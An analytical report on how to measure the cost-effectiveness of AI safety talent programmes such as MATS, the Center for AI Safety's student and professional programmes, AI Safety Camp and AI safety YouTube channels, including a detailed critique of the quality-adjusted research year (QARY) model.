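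Programmes can also match people to the wrong work. One respondent wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Żurek thinks the field's training and rewards steer people towards research even when they would be more useful elsewhere. If a fellowship turns a potential manager into a junior researcher, the placement would still count as a success, even though it moved someone from work where people are scarce to work where good candidates are plentiful.

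#### New organisations

Founders create jobs for other people and don't take an existing one. If Marius Hobbhahn is right that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, MATS deserves some credit for the work of Apollo's staff, including people it never trained. The gain from Timaeus is smaller, because its founder credits MATS only with speeding up its research agenda. In MATS's survey, a founder of Cadenza Labs, another research group, said the group would probably not have existed in any form without MATS.

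One such organisation can change a programme's result. If the hypothetical fellowship led to a new organisation with ten staff who would otherwise have worked outside the field, it would roughly double the number of workers it added. But AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni, so the credit for Apollo doesn't belong to MATS alone.

One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that founders add most by working on neglected problems, rather than by starting a fifth company to test AI models. Żurek guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a few of them have much impact.

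### Placements that may do harm

Some participants end up doing capabilities work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. If Clay's rough figure of 4.5% in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* holds for this year's research fellows, about 90 to 110 of them will work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Not all of them would do capabilities work, because AI companies also employ lawyers, policy staff and others.

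MATS reported that one respondent to its survey (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Two more alumni gave that answer after MATS had closed the data, bringing the total to three out of 74 (4%). Two of the three were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds new models, although one of them also worked on alignment. MATS has since put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one.

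At that ratio, the harm outweighs the benefit only if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers. Kidd argued in 2023 that one more safety researcher from MATS was worth five to ten average capabilities researchers, because most capabilities work mattered little and safety research still had easier problems to solve. On those numbers, the harm would cancel only 1% to 3% of the benefit.

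Modellers should apply the same deductions to harm as to benefit. Kidd also argued that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and an AI company that hires one of them could often have hired someone equally good. Both points lower the estimate of the harm MATS causes, but similar reasoning lowers the estimate of how many safety researchers it adds. A fellow who would otherwise have worked on capabilities is a special case, because moving them into safety both adds to safety research and takes away from capabilities work.

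Averages can also hide individual cases. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped with recruitment workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The participant whom the commenter most clearly influenced had at first seemed uninterested in AI safety, then decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning for capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

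#### Disagreement over which research helps

Some critics think even safety jobs at AI companies can do harm. A contributor to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic use alignment work to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, another critic says that moving so many safety researchers into these companies has put pressure on people to understate the danger. Kidd replies that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that he would like more people to do it.

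The same critic expects inexperienced founders to end up selling AI companies simulated tasks for training models, and thinks this would probably make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. A third participant in the discussion thinks building some of these tasks does more good than harm, because better-behaved models give researchers more time to catch dangerous behaviour. A donor would count such a start-up as a success or a failure of the programme depending on which view they hold.

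Rapid growth may also bring in people who care less about safety. The critic claims that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disputes this, and says mentors' ratings have risen while the acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. Someone who attended two cohorts, about two years apart, thought the criticism was "somewhat true" but that most fellows were very concerned about the risk. The higher ratings don't show that fellows care about safety, because Kidd accepts that more mentors now look mainly for the ability to carry out research.

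Another commenter accuses MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the hardest problems in alignment, in favour of others with easier and less useful projects. Kidd replies that the complaint concerns two mentors, and that MATS made a difficult decision with advice from a committee that included experts in the mentors' field. A donor who agrees with the commenter should give little or no value to placements in the research that MATS now favours, even if the fellows displaced nobody.

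## Valuing a career in research years: the Center for AI Safety's model of student programmes

In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023), the Center for AI Safety estimates how much research four student programmes produce per million dollars. Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), gives far more weight to a professor who stays in AI safety for thirty years than to an engineer who leaves after three.

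### The unit and the formula

One QARY is a year of research that meets seven conditions:

1. It contains 2,000 hours of work, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.
2. A research scientist does the work.
3. The scientist has average ability for the machine learning research community.
4. The topic is as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to keep AI systems working properly when someone tampers with their inputs.
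5. The scientist is at peak productivity.
6. The work happens now.
7. The scientist stays in the AI profession.

Work that departs from these conditions counts for more or less than one. The Center sets the weights for job, ability and topic as exchange rates. For example, it asks how many hours of work on adversarial robustness it would give up for one hour on another topic by an otherwise similar researcher. If the answer is ten, the other topic has a relevance of 10. The Center calls the weight for a person's job scientist-equivalence because it compares everyone with a research scientist.

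To value a whole career, the Center multiplies the seven factors at each moment and adds up the results over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Labour is the share of a full research year that the person works. The time discount reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, though there is no consensus on this rate.

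Suppose a PhD student joined a student group three years ago and now works on a topic with a relevance of 10. The Center gives PhD students a scientist-equivalence of 0.1 and estimates the average ability of those in its student group at 1.5. Suppose also that she is half as productive as she will be at her peak, and that she had a 90% chance of still being in AI. Discounted to the programme's start by a factor of 0.51, this year of her work is worth 0.1 × 1.5 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.9, or about 0.34 QARYs.

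If she becomes a professor, her scientist-equivalence rises to 10. A year at peak productivity 15 years after the programme, with a 70% chance of still being in AI, is worth 10 × 1.5 × 10 × 1 × 0.035 × 0.7, or about 3.7 QARYs. Even after a discount of more than 96%, that year counts for ten times as much as the year of PhD research.

To subtract the counterfactual, the Center has to describe two careers for every kind of participant, one with the programme and one without it.

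### How the weights work

The Center gives a scientist a weight of 1, a professor 10, an engineer 0.1 and a PhD student 0.1. Students in its programmes mostly have none of these jobs yet, so it estimates their chances of getting each one. A student must first pursue technical safety work seriously, for example through a research internship. Some then enter a leading PhD course, and some find a job at a strong research institution, with or without a PhD. The Center multiplies the probabilities by the weights to get the student's expected scientist-equivalence.

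The weight for professors strongly affects the result. The Center expects a PhD student to be worth about 0.67 of a scientist after graduating. As a hypothetical example, this would be the average if 5% of graduates became professors, 15% scientists and 20% engineers, because 0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.67. Professors would then account for about three-quarters of the total. If a professor counted for three scientists instead of ten, the average would fall to 0.32.

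Oliver Zhang, who gave the project high-level guidance, defends the tenfold gap between a scientist and a PhD student on the grounds that becoming a scientist is very selective and that scientists probably receive more than ten times as many citations as PhD students. Both points are reasonable, but scientists have also had more years to publish and collect citations. The Center already deducts separately for inexperience by rating a student halfway through a PhD at about half of peak productivity. If some of the citation gap comes from inexperience, the model deducts for it twice.

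Ability is a smaller factor in the model. The Center assumes that average ability falls as a programme admits more people, and estimates it at about 1.1 for Atlas, a programme for high school students, and 0.9 for its own undergraduate course. It accepts that researchers with a publication record may differ in ability by several orders of magnitude. But it doubts that anyone can predict these differences well before students become researchers, so it keeps students' expected ability close to 1.

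Relevance varies over a wider range. The Center gives some AI research a relevance of zero and some a relevance of 100. It can also model a participant's future as a mixture of topics. A student with a 10% chance of moving from a topic of relevance 0 to one of relevance 100 gains 10 points of relevance on average, as does a student with a 1% chance of moving from 0 to 1,000. A programme can therefore score well by changing many careers a little or a few careers a lot.

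### A simple example

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* introduces the calculation with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student graduates in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a professional research scientist. Those who become scientists work for 58 years, until 60 years after the programme begins. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1, instead of a topic with a relevance of 0.

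The example ignores the time discount and assumes that everyone has average ability, constant peak productivity and no chance of leaving AI. The expected benefit per student is then 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. Ten students produce 11.6 QARYs for $200,000, which is 58 QARYs per million dollars.

Each student has the same 2% chance of becoming a scientist with or without the programme, so the 2% isn't a conversion rate. All of the benefit comes from a change of research topic. By contrast, simpler models of cost per new researcher might count someone who was already going to be an AI scientist and switched to safety as a full conversion or not at all, depending on the definition.

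With the 20% discount, the 58 years of research, starting in year two, are worth about 2.9 years of research done today. Each student then produces 0.057 QARYs, and the imaginary programme's score drops from 58 to about 2.9 per million dollars.

### The four student programmes

The Center applied the full calculation to these programmes:

- The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high school students a scholarship and brought them together for ten days. It taught reasoning skills, with some sessions on AI safety.
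- MLSS was the Center's own summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates. The Center had already discontinued it and replaced it with another course, which it expected to be more cost-effective.
- The student group is a composite of several real, well-funded groups at top universities, and includes both PhD students and undergraduates.
- The undergraduate stipends come from the ML Safety Student Scholarship, which paid students who had an opportunity to do research.

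#### Cost and number of participants

The Center first assigned every participant 1.16 QARYs, as in the simple example, so that the programmes differed only in budget and number of participants. Dividing each programme's total QARYs at this stage by 1.16 gives roughly the number of participants the Center assumed.

| Programme | Budget | Approximate participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
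| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 115 | $78,000 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 55 | $6,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 155 | $2,200 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 24 | $2,100 |

For the student group, the Center counted only people who joined in the year it modelled, about a third of those it would expect the group to reach meaningfully. This avoids crediting the group with the same student's career every year. Returning members still use some of the budget, so the $2,200 figure includes spending on them as well as on newcomers.

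The Center also separated fixed costs, such as buying property or designing a programme, from costs that rise with the number of participants. Fixed costs are $1.36 million of the Atlas budget and $68,000 of the student group's, but only $1,900 of the budget for stipends. If Atlas had already paid its fixed costs, a donor funding more places would get 43 ÷ 7.64, or about 5.6, QARYs per million dollars instead of the average of 4.7. That is probably too high, because the Center expects the extra students to be less able.

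#### From participants to QARYs

The Center then added the other factors in three stages. The table shows each programme's score, in QARYs per million dollars, after each stage.

| Factors included | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Plus chances of each career, and scientist-equivalence | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
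| Plus ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Plus productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

Counting career prospects raises the stipends' score the most, nearly fivefold. Stipend recipients already have a research opportunity, and the Center assumes that taking it up makes a research career much more likely. Atlas's score rises by a factor of 2.6, while the student group's falls slightly.

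Including ability and relevance raises every programme's score, mainly because of relevance. Atlas gains the most, nearly ninefold, and MLSS the least, less than fourfold. The Center assumed that, without the programmes, MLSS students would have worked on topics as relevant as those of student group members. The student group gained more because the Center expected it to shift its members further towards relevant topics. For some programmes, the Center also assumed that some students would leave the most relevant topics after finishing a PhD, so the benefit doesn't last a whole career for everyone.

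The last stage divides the scores of MLSS and the stipends by about 50, Atlas's by about 70 and the student group's by about 20. Discounting probably explains most of this. At 20% a year, a career that starts in year two and runs to year 60 loses about 95% of its value, a factor of 20. A career that starts in year eight loses nearly 99%, a factor of about 70. Atlas's high school students will start research later than undergraduates, and the PhD students in the student group have already started.

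#### What separates the programmes

The four programmes rank in the same order in every row of the table. Atlas ranks below the student group almost entirely because of cost. Dividing the Center's final totals of 43 and 50 QARYs by the approximate numbers of participants gives 0.37 QARYs per Atlas student and 0.32 per group member, but Atlas spent about 35 times as much per person. Atlas would have had to cost about $2,700 a student to match the group's score.

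This comparison is more robust than the scores themselves. Atlas would still come last after large changes to the weights for professors or topics, unless those changes favoured high school students far more than university students. The Center noted that Atlas was about to reduce what it paid participants, but even halving its budget would raise its score only to 9.4.

The difference between MLSS and the student group depends more on judgement. Their final scores differ by a factor of more than seven, and cost per participant accounts for a factor of 2.7. The rest comes from the assumed effects on careers and research topics, and from the group's PhD students, whom the Center rated as more able and who start research sooner.

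The high score for undergraduate stipends depends heavily on how much extra research the money leads to. The Center assumed that the stipends would lead 24 students to produce 17 more QARYs, or 0.71 per student, the highest of the four programmes. Some of those students might have done the research unpaid or found money elsewhere. If the true effect were less than about 40% of what the Center assumed, the stipends would score below the student group. Following applicants who narrowly missed a stipend would help test the Center's assumption.

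### Paying researchers directly

The Center compared the programmes with two hypothetical grants. One gives a research scientist $500,000 for a year, and the other gives a PhD student $250,000 over five years. Both recipients switch from a topic irrelevant to AI safety to trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and can later trigger. The Center considers trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumes both recipients are ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher.

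| Use of money | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Scientist working on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| PhD student working on trojans | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked how funding one scientist for a year could produce more than 80 years of research. A QARY is a year of research by an average scientist on a standard topic, so, as oliver z confirmed, a year from a scientist with ten times the ability on a topic with ten times the relevance is worth 100 QARYs. Another reply from the Center's side explained that the total falls to 84 because research spread over the coming year is worth slightly less than 0.9 of research done today, and the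 scientist is very slightly below peak productivity.

The same reply roughly estimated the PhD student's value at 12.5 QARYs by multiplying 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for scientist-equivalence, five years, and 0.5 for the average discount. It attributed the difference from the model's 8.7 to rounding. But a 20% discount averages about 0.6 over five years, which would raise the rough estimate to 15. For the model to produce 8.7, average productivity or research hours must be lower than the reply suggests.

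The grants look much better under the assumption that recipients have ten times the average ability. A scientist of average ability would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars, slightly fewer than MLSS, and an average PhD student would produce 3.5, fewer than Atlas. A funder can read a scientist's papers before making a grant, so selecting for unusual ability is more plausible with scientists than with undergraduates. It is less plausible with new PhD students, who may have only one or two papers.

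The grants consist almost entirely of salary, while the student programmes' budgets exclude their graduates' later pay, which makes the programmes look better. If a donor to the stipends programme later had to pay $500,000 for one year of one graduate's research, the cost would rise from $50,000 to $550,000 and the score would fall from 340 to about 31.

The formula has no term for displacement, so every student who becomes a scientist because of a programme counts in full. Grants can also cause displacement, because a scientist who moves to research on trojans may leave a vacancy that somebody else fills. The Center gives the old topic a relevance of zero, so this does not change its estimate.

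### Criticisms of the QARY

#### Most inputs are guesses

The Center described its assumptions as first-pass guesses, most of which came second-hand "following a short moment of thought". It drew on surveys of people who run such programmes and on its own staff's knowledge, then adjusted the numbers to make them consistent and to reconcile differing beliefs. It also redefined some inputs after the practitioners had answered, so a few answers may not quite match the final definitions.

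Atlas's figures are the least reliable. The Center asked key organisers for help, but they were too busy, so it estimated the programme's values itself. It says it leaned towards optimism when it was deeply uncertain about programmes it didn't run. For instance, it gave Atlas students who skip a PhD a much higher scientist-equivalence than students in other programmes. Atlas's last place is more convincing because it ranked last even with these generous estimates. But the career assumptions don't follow a single standard across programmes, and a reader can't tell from the final table how much of each score comes from optimism.

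One reader asked the Center to say, for each main result, which inputs came from its own opinions and which from evidence such as feedback surveys. No one answered beneath the post. The distinction matters because a donor can replace an opinion with her own, but for a survey figure she needs to know who responded and when.

#### The ability figure in the code

The Center published its code, so anyone can rerun the calculations with other numbers. One reader tried to find the tenfold ability assumed for the two grants, but every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and so was the model's average ability when the reader printed it. The reader asked where the figure of ten came from and got no reply on the page.

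The scientist's total of 84 QARYs requires the ability value of ten, so the Center must have included it somewhere. It may have set the value elsewhere in the program, or the public code may differ from the version used for the published results. The same problem affects the students' average abilities of 0.9 to 1.5. These change the scores far less, but a modeller who reruns the code with every ability at 1 may not get the published figures.

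#### Relevance is the Center's own opinion

The Center decides how relevant each topic is, and these choices affect the results more than almost any others. It estimates that two plausible views of relevance could give values for a programme's benefit that differ by a factor of a thousand. The Center doesn't present its weights as a consensus, and it says one of the model's strengths is that it can show what follows from different views.

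Letting donors set the relevance of each research topic works well if they disagree about numbers but agree that safety research does good. A donor who thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is more useful than work on trojans can enter that view and recalculate. Critics who think that safety research at AI companies does harm would need to give some topics a negative relevance. The Center's lowest value is zero. The formula allows negative values, but even one could make a programme's best graduates count as its largest losses.

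Relevance also changes over time. The Center set its weights in 2023, based on its views of adversarial robustness and trojans at the time. A donor evaluating a programme in 2026 should ask whether an hour on those topics still has the same value and whether today's participants would choose them, because an outdated weight could make a programme look better or worse than it is.

#### Work outside research counts for nothing

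The model assigns zero QARYs to the work of politicians, lobbyists, and people who found research organisations and spend their time raising money. The policy fellowship Talos would score close to zero however well its alumni did.

A programme could even score below zero. Suppose a course persuades a student who would have spent 20 years studying adversarial robustness to work for a regulator instead. The model counts her research career in the counterfactual but not in the outcome, so it records a loss. If regulators need people with her training more than laboratories do, a donor using this score would penalise the course for its most useful result.

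The restriction is also unfair to broad programmes. The Center included the whole of Atlas's $9 million budget but counted only the technical safety research that might follow. Atlas aimed to develop talented young people in general, and its graduates might go into medicine, public policy or business. The Center acknowledges that it left these benefits out. If AI safety research was a tenth of what Atlas hoped to achieve, counting only a tenth of the budget would raise Atlas's score to about 47, although any such share would be a guess.

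Programmes can also have effects that can't be credited to any one participant. For example, a university might hire a professor in AI safety only after 31 students had asked for courses on the subject, so the first 30 would seem to achieve nothing and the 31st a great deal. The Center lists threshold effects like this among the factors its models might wrongly ignore. It intends the models only to support decisions, and says a programme with a low score could still deserve a place in a funder's portfolio.

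### Converting AI Safety Camp's results

In January 2024 a commenter on Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp pointed out the Center's model and asked how the camp compared. Sam Holton, who had estimated the camp's cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, did the conversion on the spot. He assumed that each new researcher would produce ten QARYs and took the higher cost:

10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 = about 333 QARYs per million dollars

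Holton said his result of 333 seemed similar to the Center's estimate for MLSS, but it was more than 17 times the published figure of 19. He had said he hadn't fully read the model, and he may have taken the number from the wrong place. The Center gives a score of 340 for undergraduate stipends, and 340 QARYs as MLSS's total benefit before the time discount. Mistaking either for the MLSS estimate would explain why he thought the results were similar.

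Joel Becker, another commenter, thought 333 was much too high for two reasons. First, many people leaving the camp become engineers, and the Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Second, no career can add up to ten discounted years at a 20% annual discount. If research this year is worth 1, next year's is worth 0.8 and the year after's 0.64, so the total never passes 5 however long the career lasts.

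Holton accepted both points and recalculated. Ten consecutive years of research are worth about 4.5 years today. He guessed from the list of participants' later jobs that half became scientists, and he gave the engineers no credit. This cut the estimate to 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per million dollars. He added that new researchers take time to enter the field, and that a three-year delay would halve the figure again, to about 38.

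| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten QARYs for each new researcher | 333 |
| Ten years of research at a 20% discount, half the newcomers scientists | 75 |
| The same, starting three years later | 38 |

Holton used only one of his four estimates of the camp's cost per researcher. With the delay included, the lowest estimate, $6,000, gives about 190 QARYs per million dollars, more than the Center's student group. The highest, $60,000, gives about 19, the same as MLSS. Holton's uncertainty about the camp's budget and conversion rate is therefore enough to move the camp from near the bottom of the Center's list of student programmes to near the top.

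Holton's conversion also leaves out some of the Center's factors, and including them could raise or lower the estimate. He gave every new researcher's topic a relevance of 1. Ability and relevance together raised the estimates for the Center's own programmes four- to ninefold, so the camp might do much better if its alumni work on topics the Center values. If 5% of the new researchers became professors, their weight of 10 would add 0.5 to the average scientist-equivalence and double the estimate. But Holton made no deduction for new researchers starting below their peak productivity or for some of them leaving AI.

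Holton's 38 and the Center's 140 for a student group are therefore not directly comparable. To compare them, somebody would have to look up the topics and jobs of the camp's alumni, apply the Center's weights to them, and estimate what the same people would have worked on without the camp. Arb Research traced the careers of 101 participants, so much of the information for the first step already exists.

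### Use since 2023

Little public evidence shows that the model has changed anyone's decisions. One reader asked beneath the post whether the Center had changed its choice of programmes because of the results, or still relied on the approach, but nobody replied there. The Center had discontinued MLSS before it published the low score, so that decision isn't evidence either way. In April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organisation, linked to the student model in an advert for a co-founder of a new body supporting AI safety groups, but the link doesn't show that the model's figure of 140 for student groups influenced the plan.

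The Center doesn't appear to have revised the student figures it published in July 2023. Some of the inputs are now out of date, including the budgets of programmes that have changed or closed. The Center urged people who disagreed with it to publish their own quantitative models. Holton wrote that he hoped to model how a funder should divide its money between programmes for different career stages, which the Center's calculation can't do because it values each programme separately. Programmes that have since published their results have mostly used simpler measures, such as ML4Good's cost per outcome.

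## Programmes that reach many people briefly: workshops, prizes and videos

A fellowship tries to change a few careers a great deal. A workshop, a prize or a video reaches hundreds or millions of people, most of whom carry on much as before. Models of these programmes multiply a very small effect per person by a large number of people, so the result comes down to one ratio:

benefit per dollar = effect per person ÷ cost per person

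The cost per person is fairly easy to work out and may be a few dollars or a few cents. The effect per person is usually too small to measure, so the modeller has to guess it, and halving the guess halves the estimated cost-effectiveness.

### The Center for AI Safety's programmes for professionals

The Center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the formula from its earlier model of student programmes to three programmes for machine learning researchers. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize contest at a leading conference. The other two took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field. One was a social, and the other was a workshop that gave awards to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. The Center also valued two hypothetical variants, a cheaper workshop and a prize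 for work on power aversion (getting AI systems to avoid seeking power).

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical power aversion prize | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |

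Even the contest scores more than twice the 170 that the Center gives to paying a talented scientist to work on trojans. This is mainly because the Center spent about $300 per person on the contest, $200 on the workshop and $15 on the social, compared with $500,000 for the scientist.

#### A 2% shift in later research

The contest shows how small the assumed effects are. The Center believed that half of the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already working on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and that the other half worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance was therefore 5.05. The Center then assumed that 2% of their later research would shift towards trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. It assumed that engineers, a large share of the entrants, would return to their old topics.

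The rise in the average from 5.05 to 5.15 fits a 2% shift only if the shift applies to the half of researchers who were not already working on trojans, which makes it 1% of all the research. If 2% of all the research had shifted, the average would have risen to about 5.25 and the long-term benefit would have been twice as large.

An evaluation of the contest could not reliably detect a shift this small. If each researcher works either on trojans or on something else, the contest raises the share working on trojans from 50% to 51%. To detect that with the usual 80% power, an evaluator would need about 39,000 entrants and as many similar people who had not entered, but the contest had about 200 entrants.

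Like many inputs to the student model, the 2% is based on practitioners' guesses, which the Center adjusted. The Center says this is not a robust way to estimate such an important number, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with a control group's. This comparison would detect a large effect, but not one as small as the Center assumed.

#### How a $5,200 social produces 150 QARYs

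Four numbers reproduce the social's benefit:

310 guests × 2.2 scientists' worth of research each × 0.051 extra relevance × 4.3 years ≈ 150 QARYs

The Center gets the 4.3 years by starting with a 60-year career and allowing for delay, lower productivity and people leaving AI. The 2.2 is above 1 because the Center counts a professor as ten scientists and nobody else as more than one, so at least one guest in eight must have been a professor. If the Center counted a professor as three scientists instead, the social's score would roughly halve.

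The 0.051 is a guess at the social's average effect on its guests. A reader of the published code found that it assumed a gain of 0.2 for 103 people, averaged over 400 guests, and asked where the 0.2 came from. Elsewhere, the code used an average attendance of about 312. Using either attendance figure throughout would raise the estimate by about 28%, so the inconsistency, if it is a mistake, makes the estimate too low. The reader still found it surprising that a social could produce half a QARY per guest.

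The Center would get an extra relevance of 0.05 if one guest in 200 switched permanently from irrelevant research to trojans. That is one or two people among 310 guests. At that rate, about one social in five would change nobody's topic. When someone did switch, the organisers could not tell whether the social was the reason.

The Center counted anyone who stayed for more than about five minutes as a guest. It credits each guest with about half the lasting shift of a contest entrant who wasn't an engineer, although the entrants spent far longer on the subject. One commenter doubted that such different programmes would have such similar effects. If the guests' shift were a tenth of the entrants', the social would score about 5,800, still above the real workshop but below both hypothetical programmes.

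The social's benefit moves in step with the assumed shift:

- Half the shift gives 75 QARYs, or about 14,500 per million dollars.
- A ninth of it puts the social level with the workshop.
- A 170th of it, or one guest in 34,000 switching to trojans, puts the social level with paying the scientist.
- With no shift, the social produces nothing. The contest would still have some value, because its entrants worked on trojans while they competed.

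The wide margin is a fair reason to fund the social. A donor who thinks the Center's guess is 100 times too high can still prefer the social to the scientist, and she can lose at most $5,200. But the Center also guessed the value of the grant it compared with the social, and the margin is not a reason to fund the social if the donor suspects that its true effect is zero.

A programme's topic matters as much as the number of people it reaches. The power aversion prize offers $15,000 less in award money than the trojan contest but has 19 times the benefit. This is because the Center rates power aversion as ten times as relevant as trojans and assumes that 2% of the entrants move to working on it. The remaining factor of about two is probably because half of the trojan contest's entrants were already working on trojans.

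### What a larger budget buys

The scores above are averages at one budget. To estimate what a programme would achieve with more or less money, the Center modelled how the number of participants changes with spending.

Event attendance depends on the budget and on the maximum number of people that each $1,000 can support. For prizes, the Center assumes that people decide whether to enter based on their expected winnings, which equal the prize money divided by the number of entrants. More prize money attracts entrants, but each new entrant reduces everyone's expected winnings, so the number of entrants settles where the two effects balance.

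Suppose a $50,000 prize attracts 200 people, each with expected winnings of $250, and that the number of entrants is proportional to the square root of expected winnings. Doubling the prize to $100,000 would then attract only about 52 more people, with expected winnings of about $397 each. The first 200 entrants cost $250 each in prize money, and the next 52 cost about $960 each.

The Center's two workshops also show diminishing returns to award money. The cheaper one differs only in having $75,000 less for awards, and it still produces 250 QARYs, compared with 360 for the full workshop. The extra $75,000 therefore produces 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, which is less than half the full workshop's average. A donor asked to top up the awards should use this marginal figure, not the average.

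The social has the best ratio but is hard to expand, because a limited number of people at a conference are willing to come to a gathering on AI safety. If $100,000 attracted twice as many guests, the social would produce about 300 QARYs. For $90,200 the donor could instead pay for the original social, the cheaper workshop and the power aversion prize, which the Center values at 890 QARYs together. That total is probably a little high, because the Center's estimates double-count people who would go to both the social and the workshop. The Center also concluded that a funder with a sizeable budget would probably want several programmes at once.

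The Center set the scaling curves very informally, matching them to survey answers about attendance at the actual budgets and to intuition everywhere else, and it asks readers to treat them with scepticism. It also assumed that average ability stays the same however many people attend. The social's score is vulnerable to wage increases, because only about $2,600 of its budget rises with attendance. A large increase could use up that money and leave nothing to spend on guests.

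### Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes

Videos go further in this direction, reaching millions of people at a few cents each. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) ranked channels by attention per dollar. They described this as early work towards a version of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, for AI safety. Chen helps run Manifund, which noted in its copy of the analysis that videos are among its most popular projects and that it might fund more of them.

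Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

Dividing total viewing time by cost gives viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch used a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. He assumed that people watch 33% of a video unless the creator sent him real figures. He counted the market value of a creator's unpaid time as a cost and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

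Abramovitch set the three weights by judgement:

- The audience weight is 1 for a random member of the human population, and usually falls between 0.1 and 100. An audience made up of only the US president might score a billion.
- The fidelity weight measures how well a video gets an important point across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. If ten minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.1.
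- The message weight runs from −1 to 1. A video that says what the evaluator most wants viewers to hear scores 1, and one that says the opposite scores −1.

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Before any quality adjustment, paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about ten minutes per dollar, and YouTube or Super Bowl advertising about eight.

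Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. The viewer-minutes in the table are approximate because most are derived from his comparisons. They do not include the quality weights or later corrections.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | 36 | 340 |
| AI Species | 35 | 330 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 230 |
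| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 160 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 130 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 28 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 20 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 18 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips rank first on views and last on minutes, so how good short clips look depends on the unit. The last place was based on Abramovitch's guess at the viewing time, because Trazzi had sent only his views. The actual figure was 4.15 million minutes, or about 160 per dollar, which is level with the fourth channel in the table. This assumes Abramovitch's cost of $26,000, for 13 weeks' work at $2,000 a week. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks that his grant had covered, which would give about 520 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch refused, because creators could then improve their scores just by not paying themselves.

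#### Robert Miles and Rational Animations

Before weighting, Miles and Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers, have almost the same number of viewer-minutes per dollar, at 32 and 28. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' a weight of 4. For fidelity, Miles has a weight of 1 by definition, and Abramovitch gave no other channel more than about 0.5. After weighting, Miles has about 380 minutes per dollar and Rational Animations has at most about 56.

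The 12 came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named Miles first. Three told him that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Most of the 50 were people he met at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, or at a regular social event. Trazzi objected that Miles was bound to come up first because he had been almost the only solo presenter on the subject for years, which is a good reason to discount the poll. The three people who credited Miles's videos for their careers are better evidence, though this relies on their own accounts of what influenced them.

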